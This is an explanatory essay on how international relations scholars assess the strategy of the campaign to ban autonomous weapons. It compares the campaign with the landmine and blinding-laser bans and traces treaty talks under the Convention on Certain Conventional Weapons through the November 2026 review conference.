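# International relations scholars on humanitarian disarmament strategy and the campaign against killer robots

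## What is the killer robots campaign, and why do scholars study its strategy?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It began in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and most of its founding members had already worked together against landmines. This kind of effort, in which NGOs and sympathetic governments try to ban or restrict a weapon because of the harm it does to people, is usually called humanitarian disarmament. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They have no treaty yet, and a review conference in November 2026 extended the talks by two years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

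Scholars of international relations disagree about how rules for such weapons come into being. Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, studies why norms, meaning shared standards of appropriate behaviour, develop around some inhumane weapons but not others. Frank Sauer, a senior researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, works on nuclear issues and emerging military technology. They argue that the campaign borrowed its methods from earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, and that those methods are poorly suited to autonomous weapons. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small network of experts that co-founded the campaign. He supports its goal, and in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) called a ban "clearly the most prudent and thus desirable outcome". Ingvild Bode has examined how states of the Global South take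 part in making norms on autonomous weapons. She and Hendrik Huelss make a rival argument, that armed forces already create norms through practice, regardless of what diplomats agree.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In an attack, a person or machine finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects it for attack and engages it. The dispute concerns the last two steps, which specialists call the critical functions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can perform both functions without further human intervention after activation, and many states share this definition. The person who launches such a weapon does not choose the specific target. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, although the definition does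 not require a weapon to be lethal.

The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence either. Some defensive systems have fired at incoming missiles for decades without AI and without a person pressing a button. Sauer calls these systems automatic rather than autonomous. The Phalanx gun on naval ships and Israel's Iron Dome repeat preprogrammed actions against inanimate targets, within tight limits, whereas an autonomous weapon would move through open surroundings over a long period and attack many kinds of targets. He concedes that the contrast is artificial, because autonomy comes in degrees. The distinction has also been hard to maintain over time. In 2016 he wrote that only precursors and technology demonstrators existed, but by 2020 he and Rosert counted the Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area before it strikes, as fully autonomous and already in service.

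Earlier weapon bans rested on one of two principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The principle of distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants. Campaigners against landmines relied on it because a mine goes off under whoever steps on it. The other principle, which protects soldiers too, forbids unnecessary suffering and was the basis for the ban on lasers designed to blind.

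### The Geneva forum and its consensus custom

Both principles shaped the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the convention's purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, while the prohibitions are in five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, so adding a sixth on autonomous weapons is legally straightforward. The parties, 128 of them by late 2026, review the convention every five years.

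The difficulty is that they decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus means no government formally objects, a weaker condition than unanimity. A government can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text pass, but a formal objection from one government can block it.

This is a custom that no written rule requires. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, describes its origin as almost accidental. Delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention required later protocols to be adopted the same way, and the parties treated the missing vote as a precedent. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that a procedure resulting from a non-decision set no rule for the future, but the parties kept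 to it.

Many governments favour consensus where national security is at stake because they think only an outcome nobody opposes will be credible and workable. Rosert, who wants to end the custom of deciding by consensus, grants that states are likelier to comply with norms they have all accepted. The General Assembly's disarmament committee often votes (on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at its eightieth session, by Ebo and Prizeman's count), but Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations. In the CCW, consensus has let a few countries block progress, as they did on incendiary and autonomous weapons at the December 2021 review conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Countries can also obstruct work through procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*,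 reported that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that year's meeting only if the parties restricted observers, and the meeting went ahead informally. Varella wrote for Reaching Critical Will, which belongs to a member organisation of the campaign and so had a stake in the dispute. Similar frustration with the CCW earlier led governments that supported bans on landmines and on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, to conclude those treaties elsewhere.

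### From a scientists' committee to a global coalition

The opposition to autonomous weapons started among academics. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield with no experience of advocacy, began calling for an international code of conduct in 2007, and in 2009 he founded ICRAC with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They sought support from the big humanitarian organisations. According to *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both declined at first because the subject sounded too much like science fiction.

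Their study draws on interviews with campaigners to trace in detail what changed. In October 2011 the topic appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch, where it circulated for about a year without urgency. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Two veterans of the cluster munition campaign had set up the British group the year before. Human Rights Watch began work on a report soon afterwards. On 17 November seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that machines could not comply with humanitarian law because the law requires human judgement. The campaign opened in London the following April with a robot handing out bumper stickers near Parliament. Of the eight organisations on its first steering committee, only ICRAC lacked close ties to the old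 landmine campaign.

The UN took up the subject quickly. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought it to the Human Rights Council in the summer of 2013, and CCW parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they made the talks more formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group could discuss and report but had no mandate to negotiate. By 2019 it had adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. That November the parties asked it to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which did not commit them to a treaty.

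Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" at the end of 2013. It became common ground, and by 2016, Sauer observed, delegates were repeating it almost like a mantra. An operator who approves whatever a screen proposes has only formal control. For control to be meaningful, the operator also needs enough information about the target, enough command of the weapon, an idea of its likely effects and time to think. The United States preferred a looser formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Sauer objected that somebody might judge no human judgement at all to be appropriate in some circumstances. "Meaningful human control" doesn't specify how much a computer may take over before control stops being meaningful, which probably helped the phrase to spread.

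The campaign grew fast. In October 2016 it had a little over 60 member groups in 26 countries, and 14 states had called for a ban. By May 2020 it had 160 NGOs in 66 countries, and 30 states backed a ban. Most of those states were in the Global South, and Austria was the only one in the European Union.

### How norms arise, and where strategy comes in

Whether 30 states is a lot depends on a theory of how norms spread. The standard one goes back to two 1998 works, one by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink and one by Margaret Keck and Sikkink. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle that starts with norm entrepreneurs, people with strong convictions who set out to persuade governments. Their example is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross and had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. If the entrepreneurs win over enough governments,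 a cascade follows in which other states adopt the norm with far less domestic pressure, because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, which many norms never reach, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between persuasion and cascade at roughly a third of all states. Their best case is women's suffrage, which took campaigners more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win in twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Some states also count for more than others. Support from France and Britain, which both produced landmines, did more for the landmine ban than support from a country that had never owned any. Yet the ban went ahead without the United States, so no single power is indispensable. Finnemore and Sikkink drew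 the threshold from past cases, and they say they have no theory of why tipping happens or how to predict it. As a rough guide, though, it suggests that the campaign was well short of tipping in 2020. Its thirty supporting states made up just under a quarter of the CCW's parties and less than a sixth of the UN's members, and no major military power was pressing for the treaty.

Keck and Sikkink also argue that to persuade an audience, activists have to frame an issue, that is, present it so that certain features stand out. Frames work best when they are simple and concrete and show bodily harm to vulnerable people. Women's networks, for instance, had campaigned for decades on discrimination and equality, but gained far more support once they presented violence against women as a human rights violation. Later scholars observed that activists also benefit from attaching a new demand to a norm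 that people already accept.

Activists also need allies, and researchers call the most influential ones gatekeepers because smaller groups wait for them to commit first. The gatekeepers on weapons issues are Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012 that their involvement was the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She expected *Losing Humanity* to move killer robots to the centre of the disarmament agenda, which happened within a year.

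Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen interpret the same events differently from Carpenter. They note that a small NGO acted first and that Human Rights Watch, which had not acted on its memo for most of a year, followed within months. They infer that organisations and their staff were competing to claim a new issue. The order of events fits that interpretation but does not refute Carpenter's, since the coalition formed only after Human Rights Watch had committed itself.

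On either reading, the choices of a few dozen people had large consequences, which is why scholars study strategy. If states adopted rules on weapons purely according to military interest, a campaign's message and forum would hardly matter. The standard account implies that they matter a good deal. The landmine treaty, which China, Russia and the United States all stayed out of, is the main evidence that activists and smaller states can create a norm against the wishes of great powers. Strategy is also worth studying because a campaign can change its message, allies and forum, but not the military value of the weapon. Sauer himself warned that armed forces have more to gain from autonomy than they ever had from blinding lasers, so even a well-chosen strategy could fail.

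Campaigners may not be entirely free to choose their strategy. Regulating degrees of autonomy would have required the technical knowledge that ICRAC's members had, while a ban on humanitarian grounds required skills that veterans of the landmine campaign had spent fifteen years acquiring. These veterans set the goal at the New York meeting, before they invited Sharkey to join. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control. What we do is humanitarian disarmament."

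## Why do Rosert and Sauer think the landmine and blinding laser campaigns are poor models?

The veterans who set the campaign's goal knew from experience how to win a ban. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) conclude that important parts of that experience do not apply to autonomous weapons. They study the campaign rather than governments partly because governments agree almost unanimously that the campaign put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda.

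Rosert and Sauer derive three groups of strategic choices from research on norms. Issue-related choices concern the message, including its framing and grafting, which means attaching a new demand to an accepted norm. Actor-related choices concern people and organisations, such as which gatekeepers to recruit, which governments to shame and which to lobby with expert advice. Institution-related choices concern the forum, which campaigners can accept, try to reform or leave. Rosert and Sauer examine all three in the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They chose the two older cases because diplomats and activists constantly cite them as parallels, and because both led to bans, one inside the CCW and one outside it.

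### Blinding lasers

From the 1960s onwards, armed forces in roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers for measuring distances, guiding munitions and training. A laser can also disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors, and the same beam can blind the crew. When diplomats first discussed laser weapons in the 1970s, they treated them as one of several future weapons, less pressing than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. Sweden and Switzerland revived the subject in 1986. The Red Cross took it up in 1989 and by 1991 had held four expert meetings on its technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. It tried to convince officials that blinding was an inhumane way to fight, without shaming governments or stirring up the public.

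Supporters of a ban had to answer the argument that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. They replied that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis could help, and that a blinded soldier would probably suffer shock, depression and isolation. They also appealed to the dread of blindness. People could imagine going blind even if they had never seen a laser weapon, and gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

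The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted a policy of not using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, while Britain and the United States wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, which would not cover accidental injuries from other lasers. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting, and the CCW's parties adopted the protocol in October 1995. Rosert and Sauer call this a preventive ban, although they mention that some variants had already reached the battlefield. The narrow wording must have made the ban easier for armed forces to accept, since they kept their range finders and target designators.

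### Landmines

Campaigners against landmines started from a worse position, because most officers regarded mines as lawful, defensive and indispensable. The Red Cross and two human rights groups published data from field hospitals showing that the problem was much larger and more widespread than anyone had known. Photographs of people who had lost limbs illustrated the harm. Campaigners pointed to farmland that nobody could use and survivors who could no longer earn a living, and they compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, which also kill indiscriminately. Studies showing that mines had little effect on how conflicts ended cast doubt on their military value. According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners also presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

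The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 and soon included more than a thousand organisations. When the CCW's parties met to review the convention in 1995, the campaign published lists that praised some governments and shamed others. The parties still agreed only to restrictions, with different rules for "dumb" mines and "smart" ones that disarm themselves after a time.

Canada then took the issue outside the CCW. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states in Ottawa and, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), ended the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The Ottawa process removed the veto that had weakened the CCW's result. Decisions could pass with a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, so opponents could observe the talks but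 not block them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

The table compares the three cases as the two authors describe them.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots" cannot tell civilians from combatants |
| Legal principle | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Distinction, though some uses may be lawful |
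| Evidence of harm | Few victims, but a familiar injury | Hospital data, photographs of victims | No data, no typical injury |
| Leading states | Sweden, France, later the United States | Canada | None |
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | CCW, then the Ottawa process with two-thirds voting | CCW, by consensus |
| Result | Ban, 1995 | Ban, 1997 | Talks without a mandate to negotiate |

### A function rather than a kind of weapon

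The bans on blinding lasers and landmines each cover a recognisable object, but Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomy is something a weapon does. Engineers will soon be able to add it, partly or fully, to almost any weapon, and a system may use it only for some tasks or at some times. Campaigners therefore struggle to draw the clear line between forbidden and acceptable weapons that a stigma requires. Rosert and Sauer admit in a note that their argument means they should stop using the term "LAWS", which they keep only for the reader's sake.

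The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung built for South Korea, illustrates the difficulty. South Korea reportedly first tested it on the border with North Korea in 2010. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green 2015) describes its cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software, which can spot an intruder two miles away by day. The gun can call out a warning and recognise raised hands as surrender, and its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres.

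Sources disagree about whether the gun needs a human command to fire. In a "human in the loop" system, the gun alerts an operator and waits for a command. In a "human on the loop" system, it selects and engages the target itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. Only the second would make it an autonomous weapon. In 2007 the leader of Samsung's design team said that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision about shooting, and Velez-Green infers that the robot was able to make that decision. A company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. In a photo caption, Human Rights Watch (2012) described the gun as a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon, able to fire if a human gives the command.

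The gun has the same cameras, barrel and bullets whether a human controls it remotely or it fires on its own. An inspector could not tell which by looking at the gun, because that depends on its software and the operators' orders. A treaty that banned the gun itself would also ban it under remote human control, while a treaty that banned only autonomous firing would in effect regulate how soldiers use a gun they may keep.

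### Four more mismatches

Because almost any weapon can be autonomous, autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. Someone shot by the SGR-A1 has an ordinary gunshot wound, whether a person or the machine decided to fire. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer also found no gruesome photographs and no data pointing to a global crisis. Governments banned blinding lasers when there were hardly any victims, so the lack of victims matters less than the lack of a typical injury. People could picture blindness in advance, but autonomous weapons have no equivalent injury and still won't have one if their spread eventually creates victims, as it may.

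The phrase "killer robots" makes up for some of this. It conveys a threat in two words, and news outlets routinely illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator. But it also makes the subject sound like science fiction, which governments that oppose a ban use to dismiss the Geneva talks as premature speculation. Lasers had the same problem in the 1970s. Rosert and Sauer think definitions based on the critical functions have since made the discussion less futuristic, though these definitions don't solve the problem of the missing category.

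Another argument, a legal one, is that autonomous weapons, like mines, cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Mines have this defect by design, and even smart mines keep it while they are live. In autonomous weapons, the defect depends on sensors and software, which engineers keep improving. Rosert and Sauer think such weapons might one day comply with humanitarian law at least as well as remotely operated ones, so they would rather base the case against them on human dignity. They add that even opponents accept that some uses could be lawful.

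The Korean border may be such a case. No civilians live in the demilitarised zone, so Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to treat any person there as an enemy. Velez-Green uses this example to argue against a universal ban, because a sentry that never tires makes an attack less likely to succeed and therefore less likely to happen. He grants that the same gun would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border. His example shows that machines may not need to distinguish civilians from soldiers in a few places, but it does not show that they can.

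The last mismatch is in government leadership. Sweden and France led the effort on lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but by 2020 no state had taken that role on autonomous weapons, and Norway and Canada had stayed fairly quiet. Norway went on to organise a treaty on cluster munitions even though only 25 states had supported Sweden's declaration on them at the CCW's third review conference, fewer than the 30 that later wanted to ban autonomous weapons. But those 25 included several European middle powers, and momentum was growing. Rosert and Sauer conclude that the campaign against killer robots was not yet in a position to leave the CCW as its predecessors had done.

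Rosert and Sauer think the earlier campaigns' actor-related methods, such as raising awareness, supplying expertise and building coalitions, work as well for autonomous weapons as they did before. The campaign against killer robots had the gatekeepers' support. Its veterans briefed diplomats in Geneva and New York and lobbied governments in their own capitals. It also reached out to engineers and technology workers, thousands of whom signed open letters. Polls found growing majorities against autonomous weapons in many countries. Rosert and Sauer instead criticise the message, the kind of treaty and the choice of forum.

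### How much two successes can prove

Both completed campaigns succeeded, and without a failed one for comparison, it is hard to tell whether their shared features caused the success or are simply common to any well-run campaign. Incendiary weapons would be a useful test, because opponents had pictures of burned Vietnamese children and an unmistakable injury, yet the CCW restricts these weapons rather than bans them. Rosert has studied that case elsewhere, but the article mentions it only in passing.

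Rosert and Sauer mention some failures but make little of them. Efforts to restrict laser weapons failed in the 1970s, and efforts on landmines produced only weak rules in 1980 and again at the first review conference. Later campaigns against both weapons succeeded, so the weapons' physical nature cannot fully explain the results. These earlier attempts are therefore probably better evidence for the importance of framing and forum than the comparison between lasers and mines. They are not conclusive, because by the time of the later campaigns the Cold War had ended and governments had begun to think about the security of individuals as well as states.

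Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the components of a strategy or identify a combination that is sufficient for success, but they say it confirms that the components are necessary. That claim goes too far. In Rosert and Sauer's own account, supporters of the laser ban won even though their campaign was less concerted than the other two and the setting was "not particularly favorable".

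The comparison also leaves out an obvious rival explanation, the military value of the weapons. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, had already compared the campaign with its landmine predecessor and noticed two of the same problems, the unclear definition and the absence of casualties. They observed that governments had agreed to ban mines before defining them, which would hardly work for a category as broad as autonomous weapons. But they thought the difference in military value was potentially the most important. By the 1990s newer technology could do most of what mines did, so the major armies could give them up. Autonomous weapons might defeat swarms of missiles or keep fighting when radio links fail, and a government that renounced them would worry about rivals that had not.

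Rosert and Sauer list several of these advantages, but in their framework they treat military value mainly as a belief that campaigners can change, as the studies of landmines seemed to do. Horowitz and Macdonald treat it more as a fact about the weapon and the threats a country faces. If Horowitz and Macdonald are right, a better strategy would help the campaign less than Rosert and Sauer suggest.

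### The landmine treaty loses members

Recent events along Russia's borders bear on this disagreement. In March 2025 Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions, the first withdrawal by any state from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then gave notice on 27 June that they would leave the landmine treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to withdraw while it is at war, declared that it was suspending its obligations, but the other parties replied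 that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

Poland's prime minister said the country aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours, according to the Counter-IED Report. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland plans to build a million mines. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for years it largely behaved as if bound by it. In December 2025, its defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

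The departing governments argue that Russia never accepted the ban and uses mines heavily in Ukraine, which puts neighbours that did accept it at a disadvantage. Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Security vs. Norms* sets out this reasoning and warns that it could spread to other treaties. Whether mines would help is disputed. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025), an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, concludes that they have no place on a modern battlefield, as campaigners argued thirty years ago. The five governments accepted a ban, then changed their minds when the threat grew, which is roughly what one would expect from Horowitz and Macdonald's argument.

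The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift. The withdrawals do not refute the Ottawa process as a way to obtain a treaty, since Rosert and Sauer compared how campaigns get rules adopted, not how long the rules last. But they do weaken a claim that Rosert and Sauer took from earlier research, that the treaty has a "social power" strong enough to make even non-members comply. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to regulate autonomous weapons without the great powers. If Russia stayed outside such a treaty, Finland and Poland would face the same imbalance over weapons that their armed forces probably value more than mines.

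## What did Rosert and Sauer propose instead, and how have their proposals fared?

Rosert and Sauer end their 2020 article with three proposals. They say campaigners should argue from human dignity instead of danger to civilians, ask for a rule that requires human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and stay in the CCW but challenge its custom of deciding by consensus. Six years later, the campaign's policy looks much like the second proposal, and its language has moved some way towards the first. Nobody has yet forced a vote in the CCW, although supporters of a treaty might now win one.

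### Dignity instead of danger to civilians

Rosert and Sauer had already made the case for dignity in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* in 2019. They observed that every major supporter of a ban argued first for protecting civilians. ICRAC mentioned the danger to civilians in the opening sentence of its founding statement, and Human Rights Watch called distinction "arguably the bedrock principle" of humanitarian law. Rosert and Sauer share the concern, because whether someone is a civilian depends on context and value judgements, and they don't think current or foreseeable software can handle either.

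Even so, they worry that technical progress could make the argument obsolete. Opponents of a ban already raise this possibility, which draws campaigners into hypothetical disputes about future machines. The argument also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as no civilians are nearby. Governments could then settle for restrictions instead of a ban and allow autonomous attacks on the high seas or inside a "kill box", an area that commanders mark out in advance.

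The argument from dignity applies no matter how well the machine works. A machine has no conception of what it means to take a life, so when it selects and kills someone, it reduces that person, soldier or civilian, to a data point. Rosert and Sauer compare this with the German constitution, which forbids treating people as objects or as means to an end. Christof Heyns had already raised the argument at the Human Rights Council in 2013, and Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross have used it too, but Rosert and Sauer complain that it gets too little emphasis. In August 2018 the CCW's expert group listed ten possible guiding principles, of which five were legal and none mentioned dignity.

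Critics answer that dignity has several meanings and no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that humanitarian law also rests on other vague terms, such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". That is fair, but armed forces have had decades to work out in manuals and training what those terms require, and they have no comparable guidance on dignity.

Another objection is that it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Rosert and Sauer argue that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society that no longer has to concern itself with killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. A sceptic could reply that an artillery shell does not recognise its victims as individuals either. The point about society is harder to dismiss, but it is a prediction about consequences, and they had recommended the dignity argument partly because it would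 not depend on consequences.

They also concede that dignity carries little weight in the CCW, which deals with humanitarian law. This did not trouble them much in 2019, because they thought the CCW would quite likely only incubate rules that governments would make elsewhere. The concession fits less well with their advice a year later to stay in the CCW.

Their case rests partly on public opinion. In an American survey from 2013, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, and in a German one from 2018, 71 per cent opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. Rosert and Sauer describe this reaction as mostly visceral and expect an appeal to dignity to strengthen it. Polling the campaign released in 2019 supports them, since opponents worried mainly about crossing a moral line.

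A survey experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024), *Algorithmic Aversion?*, gives Rosert and Sauer less support. It tested how far particular concerns shaped the attitudes of a large sample of Americans. Opinions shifted considerably with beliefs about whether autonomous weapons make more errors than weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. If the same holds in other countries, better technology could weaken much of the public's opposition, as Rosert and Sauer feared. Their moral argument could still be right, but it may persuade fewer people than they hoped.

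Campaigners have since added dignity to their message while keeping the argument about danger to civilians. Stop Killer Robots now campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", its name for technology that reduces the value of human beings. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) ran the appeal under a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". But Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) opened with the danger to civilians, as the organisation's first report had in 2012. Rosert and Sauer would be unlikely to object to this mixture, since they favoured using every valid argument and only wanted to change which one came first.

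### A duty to keep control instead of a ban on a category

Rosert and Sauer's second proposal is that humanitarian law should require meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever the weapon. They argue that autonomy is a function and not a kind of weapon, which makes it hard to define the category a treaty would ban. A positive obligation, which sets out what governments must do, avoids much of that difficulty. South Korea could keep its sentry guns on the border, provided a person made a real decision before they fired. The rule would also cover weapons that nobody has invented yet.

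The campaign was already moving in this direction. In November 2019 it published a paper setting out the elements it wanted in a treaty, beginning with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit systems that select and engage targets and are by their nature morally or legally unacceptable, and further obligations would keep all other systems that select and engage targets under control. Rosert and Sauer cite and welcome this paper in their 2020 article, so the article cannot have prompted the change. They also note that diplomats in the CCW were shifting their focus from defining the weapon to the role of the human.

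The Red Cross proposed a similar combination in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on how long, how widely and at what scale they may operate, and on the situations in which soldiers may use them. Operators would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene. The ban on targeting people draws heavily on the ethical argument that Rosert and Sauer prefer, while the limits on other weapons are mostly meant to protect civilians.

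Governments that want a treaty now usually favor this combination of bans and obligations, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the 2026 review conference for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The campaign uses the language of both bans and obligations. The web page carrying Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* summarizes the coalition's policy as a call for new law "to ensure human control over force", and also invites visitors to sign a petition for a treaty banning killer robots.

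One reason to keep the older slogan is that Rosert and Sauer's own framework favours simple, concrete and emotional messages, and "codify meaningful human control" is none of these. A duty of control is also harder to use to create stigma, because a government can say it supports the duty and already fulfils it.

A positive obligation still leaves a problem of definition. Negotiators no longer have to decide which machines count as killer robots, but they have to decide how much an operator must know and how much time the operator needs. If they leave this open, armed forces will decide for themselves, and Bode and Huelss argue that they have already begun to. The Red Cross's limits on duration, area and targets are more promising than a general requirement for human control because a commander can write them into orders, though an outsider would still struggle to check whether anyone had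 followed those orders.

### Is a vote possible in the CCW?

By 2020 frustrated campaigners were talking about leaving the CCW. Rosert and Sauer's third proposal was to fight for majority voting there first. Success would also help later campaigns on other weapons and, in their view, restore the convention to its original function.

The custom of consensus rests on Article 8 of the convention, which requires the parties to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention" but does not mention consensus. If a conference has no voting rule of its own, Article 9 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows two-thirds of the states present and voting to adopt a text. If all 128 parties voted, adoption would take 86 votes.

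The obstacles are mainly political. A government would have to call for a vote, the president would have to allow it, and most other governments would have to uphold that ruling despite protests that it broke with more than forty years of practice. Each conference also has to settle its rules of procedure before it can work normally, which gives opponents an early chance to obstruct. Some governments that want rules on autonomous weapons might refuse to support a vote because they value their own veto on other subjects.

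Outvoting Russia would produce a treaty without Russia, much as the Ottawa process did, because a protocol binds only the states that consent to it. It would enter into force once twenty states had consented. Voting would still have an advantage over leaving the convention, because the protocol would belong to a convention that the major military powers have already joined, and they would have helped to draft the text, although they might walk out.

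### The review conference of November 2026

The conference showed how consensus works when a large majority wants something else. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, then offered a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

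Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the meeting opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure soon forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Around midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted its supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

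The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the paper's judgements are partisan, but the sequence of drafts is informative. By Thursday evening, brackets marking disagreement surrounded every operative part of the proposal. "Consider and formulate", the wording of the expert group's previous mandate, had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". One draft suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

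On Friday negotiators tried a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many of them because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night the wording changed to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still provided for governments to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Delegates in the corridors said that the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

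The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. By accepting this wording, they gave up, at least for now, both tiers of the approach most of them favoured. They also agreed to work by consensus for the next two years, as under the previous mandate. Anyone who calls for a vote in the expert group will have to argue against both its mandate and custom.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the foreign ministry's reasons were that all the main military powers had accepted the need for an instrument and that the parties would settle its legal form at the end of the talks. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate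 but that the need for consensus had prevented one. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called the result a significant achievement, but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

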